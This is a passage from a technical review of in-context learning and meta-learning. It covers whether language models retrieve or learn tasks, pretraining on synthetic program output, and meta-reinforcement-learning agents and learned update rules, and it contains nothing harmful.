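where π is the prior. Only the sum grows with N. If the examples distinguish the tasks at all, the sum grows roughly in proportion to N, so the probability of the rival shrinks exponentially. This is why a few examples can be enough to retrieve a task.

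Some experiments also favour retrieval. Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which models performed a task accurately even though the examples in the prompt had random answers. They also cite a study in which example problems without answers improved performance. Such examples can help a model identify a familiar kind of task, but they can't teach it a new relation between questions and answers.

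The AI researcher François Chollet takes the strongest position. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he compares a language model to a database that training has filled with millions of small text-processing programs. A prompt acts as an address that selects some of these programs, and the model applies them to the new text. Chollet argues that because the weights no longer change, the model can only retrieve these programs and cannot solve a problem that has no equivalent in its training data.

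One of Chollet's examples is the question of which is heavier, ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, which is the right answer to the familiar trick question about one kilo of each. Chollet says developers later patched such failures one by one. He also reports that small changes in names or wording can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, as one would expect if the wording determines which stored program the model uses.

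### Why fixed weights do not rule out learning

A common reply to Chollet is that a model can store what it has learned in its activations as well as its weights, as Garg and colleagues' transformer did when it fitted new linear functions. His argument from fixed weights therefore fails as a general claim about neural networks.

Chollet could answer that the transformer was still retrieving a program, one for fitting linear functions. That is true in a sense, because outer training put the procedure there. But if a stored program can itself be a learning algorithm, retrieving one is compatible with learning a new task. The remaining dispute is over how many new tasks the stored procedures can handle, which is an empirical question. He may still be right that familiar problems make language models look more adaptable than they are.

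A model can encode information in its activations without being able to use it reliably. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models with openly available weights on contexts that gave symbols new meanings. The models often encoded those meanings but had trouble using them to predict the next token or to perform a new task called adaptive world modelling. The best closed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were also unreliable on the adaptive world modelling task.

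### New tasks built from old ones

Many tasks are new only in how they combine familiar operations. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a language model completes with 12. The examples follow the rule a + b + 1, so a model that simply retrieved addition would answer 11. To answer 12, the model only had to combine adding two numbers with adding one, both of which it could already do.

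Experiments on small models suggest that this kind of extension has limits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, tested a GPT-2 model on kinds of mathematical functions absent from its training. The model often struggled, and behaved as though it were fitting a familiar kind of function to the examples. This goes beyond looking up a stored answer, but the model is still limited to the kinds of functions it learned in training.

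Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse a way around this limit for tasks with zero prior probability. A model can't select such a task as a whole, but it may still complete it by identifying one familiar subtask at a time, each with positive probability, such as extracting a field from a record, converting it and adding up the results. Errors accumulate over the steps, so a single unfamiliar or unstable step can spoil the result.

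The analysis assumes that someone has already supplied the steps. Finding them is often the hard part. In Yadlowsky and colleagues' experiment, a model that could learn lines and waves separately could not learn their sum. Composition lets a model do more with the skills it retrieves, but the analysis does not show whether the model can find the right combination from examples alone.

### Nine tasks with artificial alphabets

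The largest direct test of the question is *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), which gave four language models nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string contained an even number of zeros or whether a sequence of moves led through a maze. Most inputs used arbitrary symbols, so the models had little prior knowledge to draw on. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 examples in the prompt.

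Accuracy generally improved with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful that people usually associate with in-context learning. The table shows results for the tasks on which de Wynter also tested conventional methods, such as decision trees and small neural networks. The first column of figures gives the language models' average accuracy with the prompt that worked best on average. He deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so the highest score he could expect was about 95%.

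| Task | Language models, average (%) | Best language model (%) | Best conventional method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fixed pattern in a string | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Even number of zeros | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Checking a vending machine's balance | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Checking operations on a stack | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Recognising a reversed string | 61 | 77 | 72 |

The conventional methods did better than the average language model on three of the five. But those methods were trained on 2,000 examples, twenty times as many as any prompt contained, so the comparison doesn't show that language models learn less from the same data.

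In another test, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started very low, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with sensible instructions. The formula for the log odds would predict this, since a single instruction adds a fixed amount of evidence while the examples keep adding more. Tong and colleagues extend the argument to instructions that training never paired with the task, as long as the real model stays close to their theoretical one. But if every example comes with a different misleading instruction, the misleading evidence can grow too, and more examples may not help.

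The models also did worse when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the examples. The drop was greatest when the models wrote out their reasoning step by step. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but not a robust form of it, because the models rely too much on accidental regularities in the examples.

His standard for robust learning is demanding because it requires a learner to do well on test data from any distribution, whereas the usual theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. The conventional methods also got worse under the shift in every task but one, so most of them would fail the standard too. A fairer conclusion is that these models did learn from examples, with uneven success. When the task was computing the vending machine's balance rather than checking it, the average never rose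 above 16%, and extra examples made almost no difference.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4o and Mixtral. De Wynter did not test reasoning models, which he expected to score higher but still perform unevenly across tasks and remain sensitive to shifts.

### Randomly drawn languages

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, tested reasoning models, including GPT-5. To avoid choosing familiar problems, they drew tasks at random from all *finite automata* with three states and three input symbols. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and outputs 0 or 1 according to its current state.

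For example, a simple automaton might output 1 whenever it has read an even number of a's so far. Given the symbols a, b, c, a, b, it outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. In the main test, a model received 30 symbols and the outputs for the first 29, and had to predict the last output. In a second test, it received 30 strings that an automaton accepted and had to complete a new string so that the automaton would accept it too.

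Gupta and colleagues compared the models with *n-grams*, which search the earlier text for the last few symbols and copy whatever usually followed them. They also tried every three-state automaton that fitted the examples, which gives a practical upper limit on accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Predicting the next output | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
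| Constant or random guessing | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| 4-gram | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| 6-gram | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Best language model, no explanation | 88.7 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5, no explanation | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5, told the structure | 96.7 | 87.5 |
| Trying every automaton | 96.4 | 100.0 |

Without an explanation of the task, every language model did worse than the 4-gram. Gupta and colleagues infer that in-context learning can't match even very primitive methods on unfamiliar problems. Transformers that other researchers had trained specifically on automata did beat n-grams, so the architecture doesn't explain the language models' poor results.

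When GPT-5 was told that a three-state automaton had produced the outputs, it predicted them as well as the exhaustive search did. The explanation didn't specify which of 78,786 automata had produced them. GPT-5 could therefore learn the particular rule from 29 outputs, and had failed only to consider the right kind of rule without a hint. The n-gram needs no hint because its method already suits such data.

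This counts against the view that language models can't handle anything new, although the set of automata is small enough that some may have appeared in training. It also agrees with the protein experiment of Filbry and colleagues, in which models that reasoned in writing did well once the prompt listed the possible hypotheses. On the string completions, however, GPT-5 did worse than the 4-gram even with the explanation. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5 on only 30 automata, so its exact scores are uncertain by several points.

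### Learning from rules and descriptions

All these tests teach a task through input-output pairs or sequences of outputs. Lampinen and colleagues define in-context learning broadly, so learning from input-output pairs is only a small part of it. The simplest example is a network that repeats a list of numbers after a delay. It can repeat lists it never saw in training, so it has briefly retained new information. In more complex examples, models adopt roles, continue a series of measurements, or improve after reading explanations of the answers.

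Lampinen and colleagues propose testing three aspects of such learning separately: whether the information is new, whether the model can acquire it when it is presented in different ways, and whether the model can apply it flexibly. This is more useful than classifying a model as either retrieving or learning, because a model may succeed at one aspect and fail at another, as did the models that encoded new meanings but couldn't use them.

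*CL-bench* (2026) tests how well models learn from documents instead of worked examples. It contains 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that require knowledge absent from training, and each task has about 17 grading criteria on average. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original tests, solved 23.7% of the tasks.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, investigated why models fail on it. They tried twelve methods that helped a model search the context, reflect on its answer or verify it, but these did little better than supplying the whole context. The answers often missed a local requirement, such as a format, a special rule or a condition for a complete answer. Of these requirements, 76.7% were not stated in the user's question, but 95.5% could be traced to the context. The models therefore had nearly all the information they needed, but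 had to recognise which parts applied.

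## Models trained only on the output of computer programs

Text contains facts about the world as well as general patterns such as repetition and nesting, and a language model may rely on either when it predicts a sentence. Researchers can separate the two by training a model on sequences that contain no such facts. If the model's predictions of real text then improve as it receives more of that text, the improvement must come from the procedure it learned in training.

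Computer programs can supply training sequences. In the basic method, researchers generate random programs, run each one on a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and train a network to predict the output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. Computers store text, images and sound as bytes, so the same network can accept all of them. The researchers then measure the network's predictions on real data without changing its weights.

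The programs can be very short. In one of the languages used, + adds one to the current memory cell, a full stop outputs the cell's value, and square brackets repeat whatever is inside them until the cell holds zero. The program

+[.++]

outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. After 255 the value wraps round to 1, so it never reaches zero and the program runs until it hits a limit. The network receives only the numbers, and each sequence comes from a different program.

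### From random programs to random networks

Grau-Moya and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 to approximate Solomonoff induction. Their programs ran for up to 1,000 steps, used 200 memory cells and produced up to 256 symbols. They trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on about 64 million of these outputs.

Nobody can calculate the ideal loss on data generated by programs, so the networks were compared with an upper limit on it, based on the length of the program behind each sequence. Every network's loss was below this limit, although none had access to the programs, and larger networks generally did better. The limit is loose, however, so a loss below it doesn't show that a network is close to ideal.

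Transformers trained on program output showed only a small gain in accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues didn't test natural data, and they pointed out that a universal machine may not give much probability to the tasks people care about. But they proved that researchers can favour some programs over others and still cover every computable source, as long as every program has some chance of being drawn. In their own programming language, a better way of drawing programs produced 137 times as many interesting ones.

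In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tested the idea on natural data, using random networks in place of random programs. He passed random characters through an LSTM with random weights, then fed some of the results through further random LSTMs. He proved that repeated passes can imitate a universal machine running for a limited number of steps. He then trained a transformer on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long.

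Bloem compared the transformer with a Markov model, which works much like an n-gram model. The transformer did substantially better on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, and larger transformers did better still. On most of his artificial sources, the transformer did no better than the Markov model. One of these sources repeatedly produced six random bits followed by the same six in reverse, and the transformer failed to master even this simple rule, although it predicted real text fairly well. Bloem calls the name "universal" a slight overstatement for his method.

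### A generator that adapts to the learner

Few random programs produce anything worth learning, and which ones are useful changes as the learner improves. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, therefore trained a second network to write the programs. Both networks were transformers that started from random weights. In each round:

1. The generator writes new programs. The software adds some programs from earlier rounds and slightly altered copies of successful ones.
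2. A universal machine runs all of them.
3. The learner takes one step of gradient descent to predict their outputs better.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator so that it writes more programs of the kind that earned a high reward.

The reward can't simply be the learner's loss, because the generator could then succeed by printing random bytes, which are hard to predict but have nothing in them to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead gave each program the reward

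r = | ∇L(y) · P(θ_past − θ_now) |,

where L(y) is the learner's loss on the program's output y, and ∇L(y) is the gradient, which gives the effect on that loss of a small change to each weight. The learner's current weights are θ_now, and θ_past are its weights from halfway through training so far. P rescales the weights in the same way as the learner's optimiser. If the learner has already mastered an output, the gradient is close to zero and so is the reward. Random bytes produce a gradient, but it usually has little to do with the direction in which the weights have been moving. The reward is high for outputs that the learner can't yet predict but that build on what it has recently been learning.

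Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on web text, images, speech, melodies, DNA, source code and formal mathematics. None of this data changed either network's weights, but the researchers chose the learning rates, the batch size and one other training setting according to the average loss on web text and DNA. This may have slightly improved the results on those two, but it could not have taught the learner any words or genes.

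For comparison, other learners were trained on programs drawn at random from the same instructions, with no generator to improve the programs. The table gives the loss, in bits per byte, of small learners with about a million weights. This is the average log loss per byte, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values gives a loss of 8.

| Data | With the generator | Fixed random programs |
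|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Formal mathematics | 3.38 | 7.39 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Speech (8-bit audio) | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The choice of program generator made a large difference on everything except random bytes, where no learner could do better than 8 bits per byte. Learners trained on fixed random programs also improved much more slowly as model size and computation increased. Using a universal language was therefore not enough, and the programs also had to be chosen well.

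The generator also found structured programs unusually quickly. Within 512 rounds it had written programs that output Fibonacci numbers, powers of three, and quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these among 164 million programs drawn at random, the equivalent of more than 150,000 rounds. They haven't tested whether these programs cause the better predictions on natural data. But new learners trained on programs saved from longer runs of the generator predicted text, audio and images better than those trained on programs from shorter runs, which is good evidence that the generator's data improved.

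A hand-designed source of training data can still do better than self-play on the data it suits. Learners trained on random grammars, which produce nested structures like those of language, beat the self-play learners on text and code but did much worse on images, music and speech.

### How far the loss has fallen

To measure the effect of computation, Cowsik and colleagues trained models of several sizes, up to about 24 million weights, and fitted the best loss at each level of computation C with the formula

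L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

Here E is the floor that the loss approaches, and α sets how quickly it does so. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text are lower, from about 0.05 to 0.10. For C code α was 0.116, compared with a higher value of 0.17 for models trained directly on code. Because the values are broadly similar, Cowsik and colleagues suggest that general patterns may account for an important part of what models gain from additional natural data.

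That interpretation is plausible, but the exponents are weak evidence for it. The fitted exponent for images was 0.145 with the bytes in one order and 0.066 in another, so the value depends heavily on details that shouldn't matter. Models with similar exponents can also have different losses, because each loss curve approaches its own floor. Cowsik and colleagues expect a higher floor for a model trained without natural data, since computation alone can't supply facts about a particular world.

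The small self-play learner predicted text much worse than a model of similar size trained on real text. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) trained a transformer with 0.69 million weights, starting from random weights, on 10,000 encyclopedia articles. It reached about 2.5 bits per byte on new articles, while the self-play learner scored 5.34 on web text. The test texts differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. A loss of 2.5 bits is equivalent to choosing among fewer than six equally likely bytes, and 5.34 bits to choosing among about 40. Predicting bytes only from how often each one occurs gives roughly 5 bits on ordinary text, so the small self-play learner did worse than that, though larger ones improved on its score.

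The DNA result is also less impressive than it looks. The DNA file has eight symbols, uppercase and lowercase A, C, G and T, with lowercase commonly marking repetitive stretches. Recognising these eight symbols reduces the loss from 8 bits to 3. Since uppercase and lowercase letters come in long runs, a model can get close to 2 bits by continuing the current case and guessing evenly among the four nucleotides. The learner could therefore score 2.29 without finding anything specific to biology.

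### Learning from a few examples

Cowsik and colleagues also tested whether the learner could infer a task from worked examples in its input. In the addition task, each example is a zero, two numbers and their sum, with sums wrapping round after 255. The learner might receive

0, 3, 4, 7, 0, 10, 5, 15, 0, 6, 2

and should continue with 8. The other tasks were finding the largest or smallest of several numbers, reversing a string, looking up values in a list of pairs, and keeping track of a stack, where the last item added is the first removed.

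With enough examples, the learner almost always reversed strings, looked up values and tracked a stack correctly. It also improved at the three numerical tasks. On the addition task, it first guessed common bytes, then copied earlier ones, and after several confident mistakes spread its probability widely. After about four examples it was adding the lower half of each number's binary digits correctly, and by eight examples it was adding the upper half correctly too.

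This is real in-context learning, since eight examples can't serve as a lookup table for 65,025 possible pairs of inputs. But countless other rules also fit eight examples, so the learner must already have been biased towards addition. One of the language's instructions adds the value of one memory cell to its neighbour, so sums were probably common in outer training. The result is closer to task retrieval than to learning a new operation, although the learner had to recognise addition in an unfamiliar format.

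The comparison model trained on fixed random programs showed little sign of learning from examples, and the one trained on grammars did well only at looking up values. The generator therefore improved the learned procedure as well as the loss. The learner's procedure works on several kinds of data, but the learner has very little useful competence. A few lines of ordinary code can do all six tasks perfectly, and a model that has never been given a sentence can't answer questions about the world.

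### A million bytes of context

The models of Cowsik and colleagues could take in only 4,096 bytes at once, which limited how much of a language they could learn at run time. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a larger model, with about 300 million weights, that can take in a million bytes, or roughly 200,000 English words.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich generated the model's training data with small random programs that resemble TabPFN's structural causal models but run over time. Each program has 8 to 32 variables. At every step, it recalculates most of them from some of the others, with a little noise, and then turns eight of the variables into a byte. Some variables change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or even less often, which creates long-range patterns. They chose the generator's settings by how well models trained on its output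 predicted natural language, so here too real text was used in the design, but not to update the model's weights.

They tested the model on Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. The languages aren't directly comparable, because an English letter usually takes one byte while a Chinese or Hindi character takes three. The model also compressed source code, music and speech better than gzip and PPMd, two general-purpose compression methods. On speech, it needed 4.18 bits per byte, compared with 4.90 for PPMd. On bacterial DNA it needed 1.94 bits, barely less than the 2 bits that guessing evenly among four letters would take.

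These results on text are much stronger than those of Cowsik and colleagues, but the model and its context were also far larger, so the comparison doesn't show which training data are better. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that even after a million bytes, their model predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models.

The model learned slowly and unreliably from examples. After 8,192 examples of picking the larger of two three-digit numbers, it was right 97% of the time when the smaller number was half the larger, but only 68% of the time when it was 14/15 of the larger. A model that had worked out the rule would be right in both cases. It also made no progress on predicting the binary digits of π, even after seeing a million of them. A short program can generate those digits, so Solomonoff induction would eventually predict them.

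### Program output as preparation for real data

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (March 2026), Lee, Han and colleagues used synthetic sequences only as a first stage before ordinary training on language. A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which updates each cell based only on its neighbourhood. For each sequence, they used a new small network with random weights as the rule. They first trained their models to predict 164 million tokens describing these grids, then trained them on text, mathematics or code.

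In the largest experiment, a model with three billion weights was then trained on 98 billion tokens of web text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 6% lower than that of a model without the first stage, and it reached that model's final level 1.6 times as fast. Training first on the automata also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Benefits on practical tasks were smaller. Given 32 attempts at each problem, a 1.6-billion-weight model solved 37.9% of a set of school mathematics problems with the first stage and 36.6% without it. The gain on a programming test was not statistically significant.

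These models are far more capable than Cowsik and colleagues' learners because they also trained on language, so they don't show how much a model can do after training on synthetic data alone. Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network after the first stage and found that resetting the attention layers did the most damage. Because those layers help a model infer a rule from context, the result suggests that this ability carries over from the first stage.

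Cowsik and colleagues tried a similar second stage with their own learner. It needed 320 million bytes of audio to finish training, while a model starting from random weights needed 496 million. For images, the amounts were 421 million and 588 million bytes. These figures don't include self-play, and the difference in loss between the two models had narrowed considerably by the end.

Gu and colleagues used real data to select the programs. A language model repeatedly rewrote a data-generating program, and they kept a new version only if a small transformer trained on its output did better after further training on the target data. The resulting programs beat hand-written ones, but here too the advantage shrank. The lead over other synthetic sources and over no synthetic training was 0.78–1.55 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps on real data and 0.06–0.14 after 20,000, so most of the benefit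 was faster learning.

Researchers don't yet know whether synthetic data could replace text altogether. Lee and colleagues found that adding more synthetic data doesn't always help. When each automaton cell had 10 or 15 possible states, the benefit peaked at a moderate amount of data, but with only two states it kept growing. The best automata also depended on the target, and were more regular for code than for web text.

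## Agents and update rules that learn by trial and error

Unlike the learners described so far, which are given their examples, a reinforcement learner has to produce its own by acting in an environment and seeing which actions bring rewards. It must therefore explore as well as learn from what it finds.

Researchers have meta-trained such learners in two ways. One is to give an agent a memory and train it in many environments, so that it can learn a new one by acting in it while its weights stay fixed. The other is to train an *update rule*, a network that adjusts the weights of other networks as they learn. Memory-based agents learn new tasks much faster, but update rules have worked in environments far less like the ones they were meta-trained in.

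### RL² and the value of exploring

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) treats learning itself as a task for reinforcement learning. Its agent is a recurrent network that gets several attempts at each environment. At every step, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the resulting reward, and a signal for whether the attempt has ended. Its memory carries over between attempts and resets only when a new environment begins. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over all the attempts.

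Training an agent on its total reward can give it a reason to explore. Suppose slot machine A pays out 60% of the time, while machine B either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. A player with one turn should choose A. With ten turns, always choosing A brings 6 payouts on average. A player who tries B first can stay with it if it pays, for 10 payouts, or switch to A if it doesn't, for an average of 5.4. This strategy brings 7.7 payouts on average. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the trade-off between exploring and using what one knows is only implicit in the objective.

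Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines with random payout probabilities. The table compares the average number of payouts for RL² and two methods designed by people: the Gittins index, which is optimal for a closely related problem, and Thompson sampling, which is simpler and also uses Bayes' rule.

| Machines | Turns | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
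| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did worse than the Gittins index on the longest problem. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the index, so the network could carry out a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

They also trained an agent to find a target in mazes of 5 × 5 cells, using only views from inside the maze. In new mazes of that size, its average successful route shortened from 52 steps on the first attempt to 39 on the second. In mazes of 9 × 9 cells, which outer training had not included, the average fell from 180 steps to 152. The learned procedure therefore also worked in larger mazes, but less reliably, since the second route was at least as short as the first in 71% of them, compared with 92% of small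 mazes. Even in small mazes, the agent sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched for it again.

### AdA and its 10⁴⁰ tasks

DeepMind applied the same idea on a much larger scale with its Adaptive Agent, or AdA (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*). AdA was trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, some objects, a goal, and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. Some or all of a task's rules can be hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

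Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory. In one test task, bringing the wrong pair of objects together led to a dead end. AdA tried different combinations on its early attempts, and once it found the right one, it collected those objects more efficiently on later attempts.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from, so Bauer and colleagues compared two ways of selecting tasks. One ran the agent on each new task alongside a policy that did nothing, and used the two scores to decide whether to keep the task. The other kept an archive of tasks with high estimated *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent earned and the most it could have earned. Both worked much better than random selection, and the archive gave the best results when the agent had many attempts. The selected tasks also became harder as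 the agent improved, although neither method directly selected for difficulty.

The main single-player agent had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Bauer and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution, and its score rose with more attempts on more than 80% of them. On 30 tasks written by hand, its typical score rose at least as steeply as that of human players. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so their rate of improvement is more informative than their scores.

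People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. Bauer and colleagues let AdA observe a demonstration during its first attempt, and this improved its later scores even though outer training had included no demonstrations. However, demonstrations by people could not make up for the gaps in its training tasks.

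A plain recurrent network of similar size failed to adapt in XLand, but with attention over earlier steps it did nearly as well as a transformer. Increasing the task pool from 200 million to 25 billion tasks also improved performance, especially with a larger network. As in the simpler experiments on task diversity, larger networks seemed to overfit more on fewer tasks.

AdA had at most six attempts per task during outer training, and at run time it stopped improving after about 13 attempts. When it was trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory, it kept improving for more than 30 minutes. How long an agent keeps learning therefore depends partly on its outer training.

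These results show fast learning within a very large family of tasks but not transfer to a different family, because outer training could have produced any of the 1,000 test tasks, and the hand-written tasks took place in the same simulated world.

### Learning from recorded experience

AdA had to generate all its training experience by acting. *Algorithm distillation*, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead uses recordings of other reinforcement-learning algorithms as they learn. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes how a transformer learns to predict each recorded action from the history before it. Because the recorded behaviour improves over time, the transformer has to continue the improvement to predict accurately. A related method gives a transformer some experience from a task and trains it to predict what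 an expert would do next.

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) applied the expert-prediction method to 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, driving and the control of heating systems. They tested the 928-million-weight model on 46 tasks withheld from training, giving it 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations for each. Scores were scaled so that random actions earned 0% and the expert earned 100%. The model reached 102% on driving, 100% on a set of control problems, and 92% and 78% in two domains about energy use in buildings.

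These scores show that the model can use demonstrations of a new task, which is easier than discovering a good strategy without them. The withheld tasks also came from the same ten domains as the training tasks. Polubarov and colleagues gave each group of tasks with the same observations and actions its own input and output layers, so a domain with a new format would need new layers and more outer training.

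### What a transformer stores when it learns a maze

Scores alone don't reveal how an agent learns a new environment. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined this inside small transformers, which they trained by the expert-prediction method to find rewards in simple mazes. One transformer learned open 5 × 5 grids and another learned branching mazes. Each transformer received a record of another agent's wandering, followed by the current place, and had to choose the next move. An arbitrary list of ten numbers stood for each place. The lists were new in every test, so the transformer could not recognise places from training.

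In the grids, the transformer usually performed nearly as well as possible once the record contained a single encounter with the reward. It also found shortcuts in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves, and these shortcuts often passed through places that did not appear in the record.

Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually either learn a value for each place, meaning the reward to expect from there, or plan a route through the places leading to the reward. Fang and Rajan found that neither description fitted the transformers. In the branching mazes, the researchers could read off accurate values only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the whole journey. The transformers were also unlikely to be planning, because they still chose correctly when they could not look up the places along the route at the moment of decision.

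The grid transformer instead combined its memories into a map. It computed coordinates for the current place and the reward, then moved towards the reward. The other transformer processed its memories before it had to choose a move. Starting from the reward, it linked remembered moves together and marked those on the path between the reward and the root of the maze. When choosing a move, it looked for a marked memory of the current place and, if there was none, went back towards the root. This default works well because only 6 of the 127 places in the test maze require a move deeper into the branches.

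Both transformers therefore stored the results of calculations alongside the original experience. Their methods are fast because they rely on the shape of the training environments. For example, heading straight for the reward works on an open grid but would often lead into a wall in an ordinary maze.

### Agents that ignore a new reward

A new task can have unfamiliar surroundings, an unfamiliar objective, or both. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two separately and found that standard meta-trained agents readily overfit to the objectives in their outer training. On a small grid problem, training on more environments or more objectives improved generalisation, but good performance on new tasks required a wide variety of both.

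In the clearest failure, Grigsby and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 versions of a simulated walking robot, with different body shapes, joints and friction, but always rewarded it for walking forwards. The agent could then walk with new bodies, but it failed to respond when they rewarded it for crouching, walking backwards or walking in a crouch. Every training environment had the same objective, so the agent had never needed to work out from its rewards what to do.

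A standard agent also did poorly in a navigation problem when the goal lay in a quarter of the map that had contained no goals during training. Goddard and colleagues' transformers learned linear functions despite a similar gap in training, but they received examples of each new function. A reinforcement learner can fail before it has a reward to learn from, because an agent that has learned to search only three quarters of the map may never find the reward in the last quarter.

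Grigsby and colleagues' own method, MetaBFM, gives the agent another way to infer its objective. During training, the agent learns a list of features φ(s) for each situation s, and how to act for many possible objectives. A list of weights z describes each objective, with the reward in situation s assumed to be about φ(s)·z. At run time, the method finds the weights that best fit the rewards r so far,

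z* = the z that minimises Σᵢ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)·z)²,

and the agent then acts as it has learned to act for that objective. This is least squares, so it can estimate objectives that outer training never rewarded.

With this method, the agent learned the three new walking and crouching objectives. It also did much better than the standard agent when goals lay in the excluded quarter of the map. There it kept improving for more than 20 attempts, though it had trained with only three. Grigsby and colleagues suggest it may be able to do this because the objective is estimated outside the network's weights. A second mode, which follows rewards in the usual way, nearly matched the standard agent on familiar objectives.

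MetaBFM still failed on the hardest test of transfer. After training on 45 robot-arm tasks, it could not learn the five withheld tasks in either mode. It did learn to reach hidden target positions in all 50 environments, an objective that was new but required only familiar movements. The method therefore helped the agent pursue more objectives with the skills it already had, but did not enable it to learn new skills for handling objects.

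### Update rules that train other networks

An update rule trains a new network, starting from random weights, to act in the environment, rather than acting there itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the formula that turns experience into weight changes. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used outer training to produce this formula as a network, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

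The agent that LPG trains gives a probability for each action and also produces a prediction y, a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. LPG goes through the agent's recent experience from the last step to the first. For each step, its input consists of:

- the reward, and whether the attempt ended;
- how heavily to discount later rewards;
- the probability that the agent gave to the action it took;
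- the agent's predictions before and after the step.

It then gives two outputs. A number π̂ sets how far to raise or lower the probability of that action, and ŷ is a target for the prediction. The agent's weights θ change in proportion to the average of

π̂ ∇ log π(a|s) − α ∇D(y‖ŷ),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, D is the KL divergence, and α sets the importance of the prediction. The first term makes the action more or less likely, and the second brings the prediction closer to its target.

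Outer training adjusts LPG so that the agents it trains earn more reward. The agents' predictions came to contain information about future rewards, even though outer training doesn't specify what they should mean. Oh, Hessel and colleagues could recover an agent's expected reward from its predictions almost as accurately as from a conventional value estimate. They could also recover its expected reward over shorter periods.

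The researchers discovered the rule in 15 toy environments. Most were small grids with objects to collect, and the rest were chains of choices in which the first choice determined a reward at the end. They then used the rule to train new agents on Atari video games, and these agents played 14 of the games better than humans. The rule was still weaker overall than A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, though it did better on a few games. The researchers set the learning rate and similar options by hand for the new environments, as people do with ordinary algorithms.

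LPG did better on Atari when trained on more toy environments, and some environments were more useful than others. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined the two effects separately. Training on more random grids improved transfer to a simplified version of Atari, but five carefully designed grids worked better than 64 random ones.

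Their method, GROOVE, finds useful grids automatically. It trains one agent with A2C and another with the learned rule, then scores each grid by

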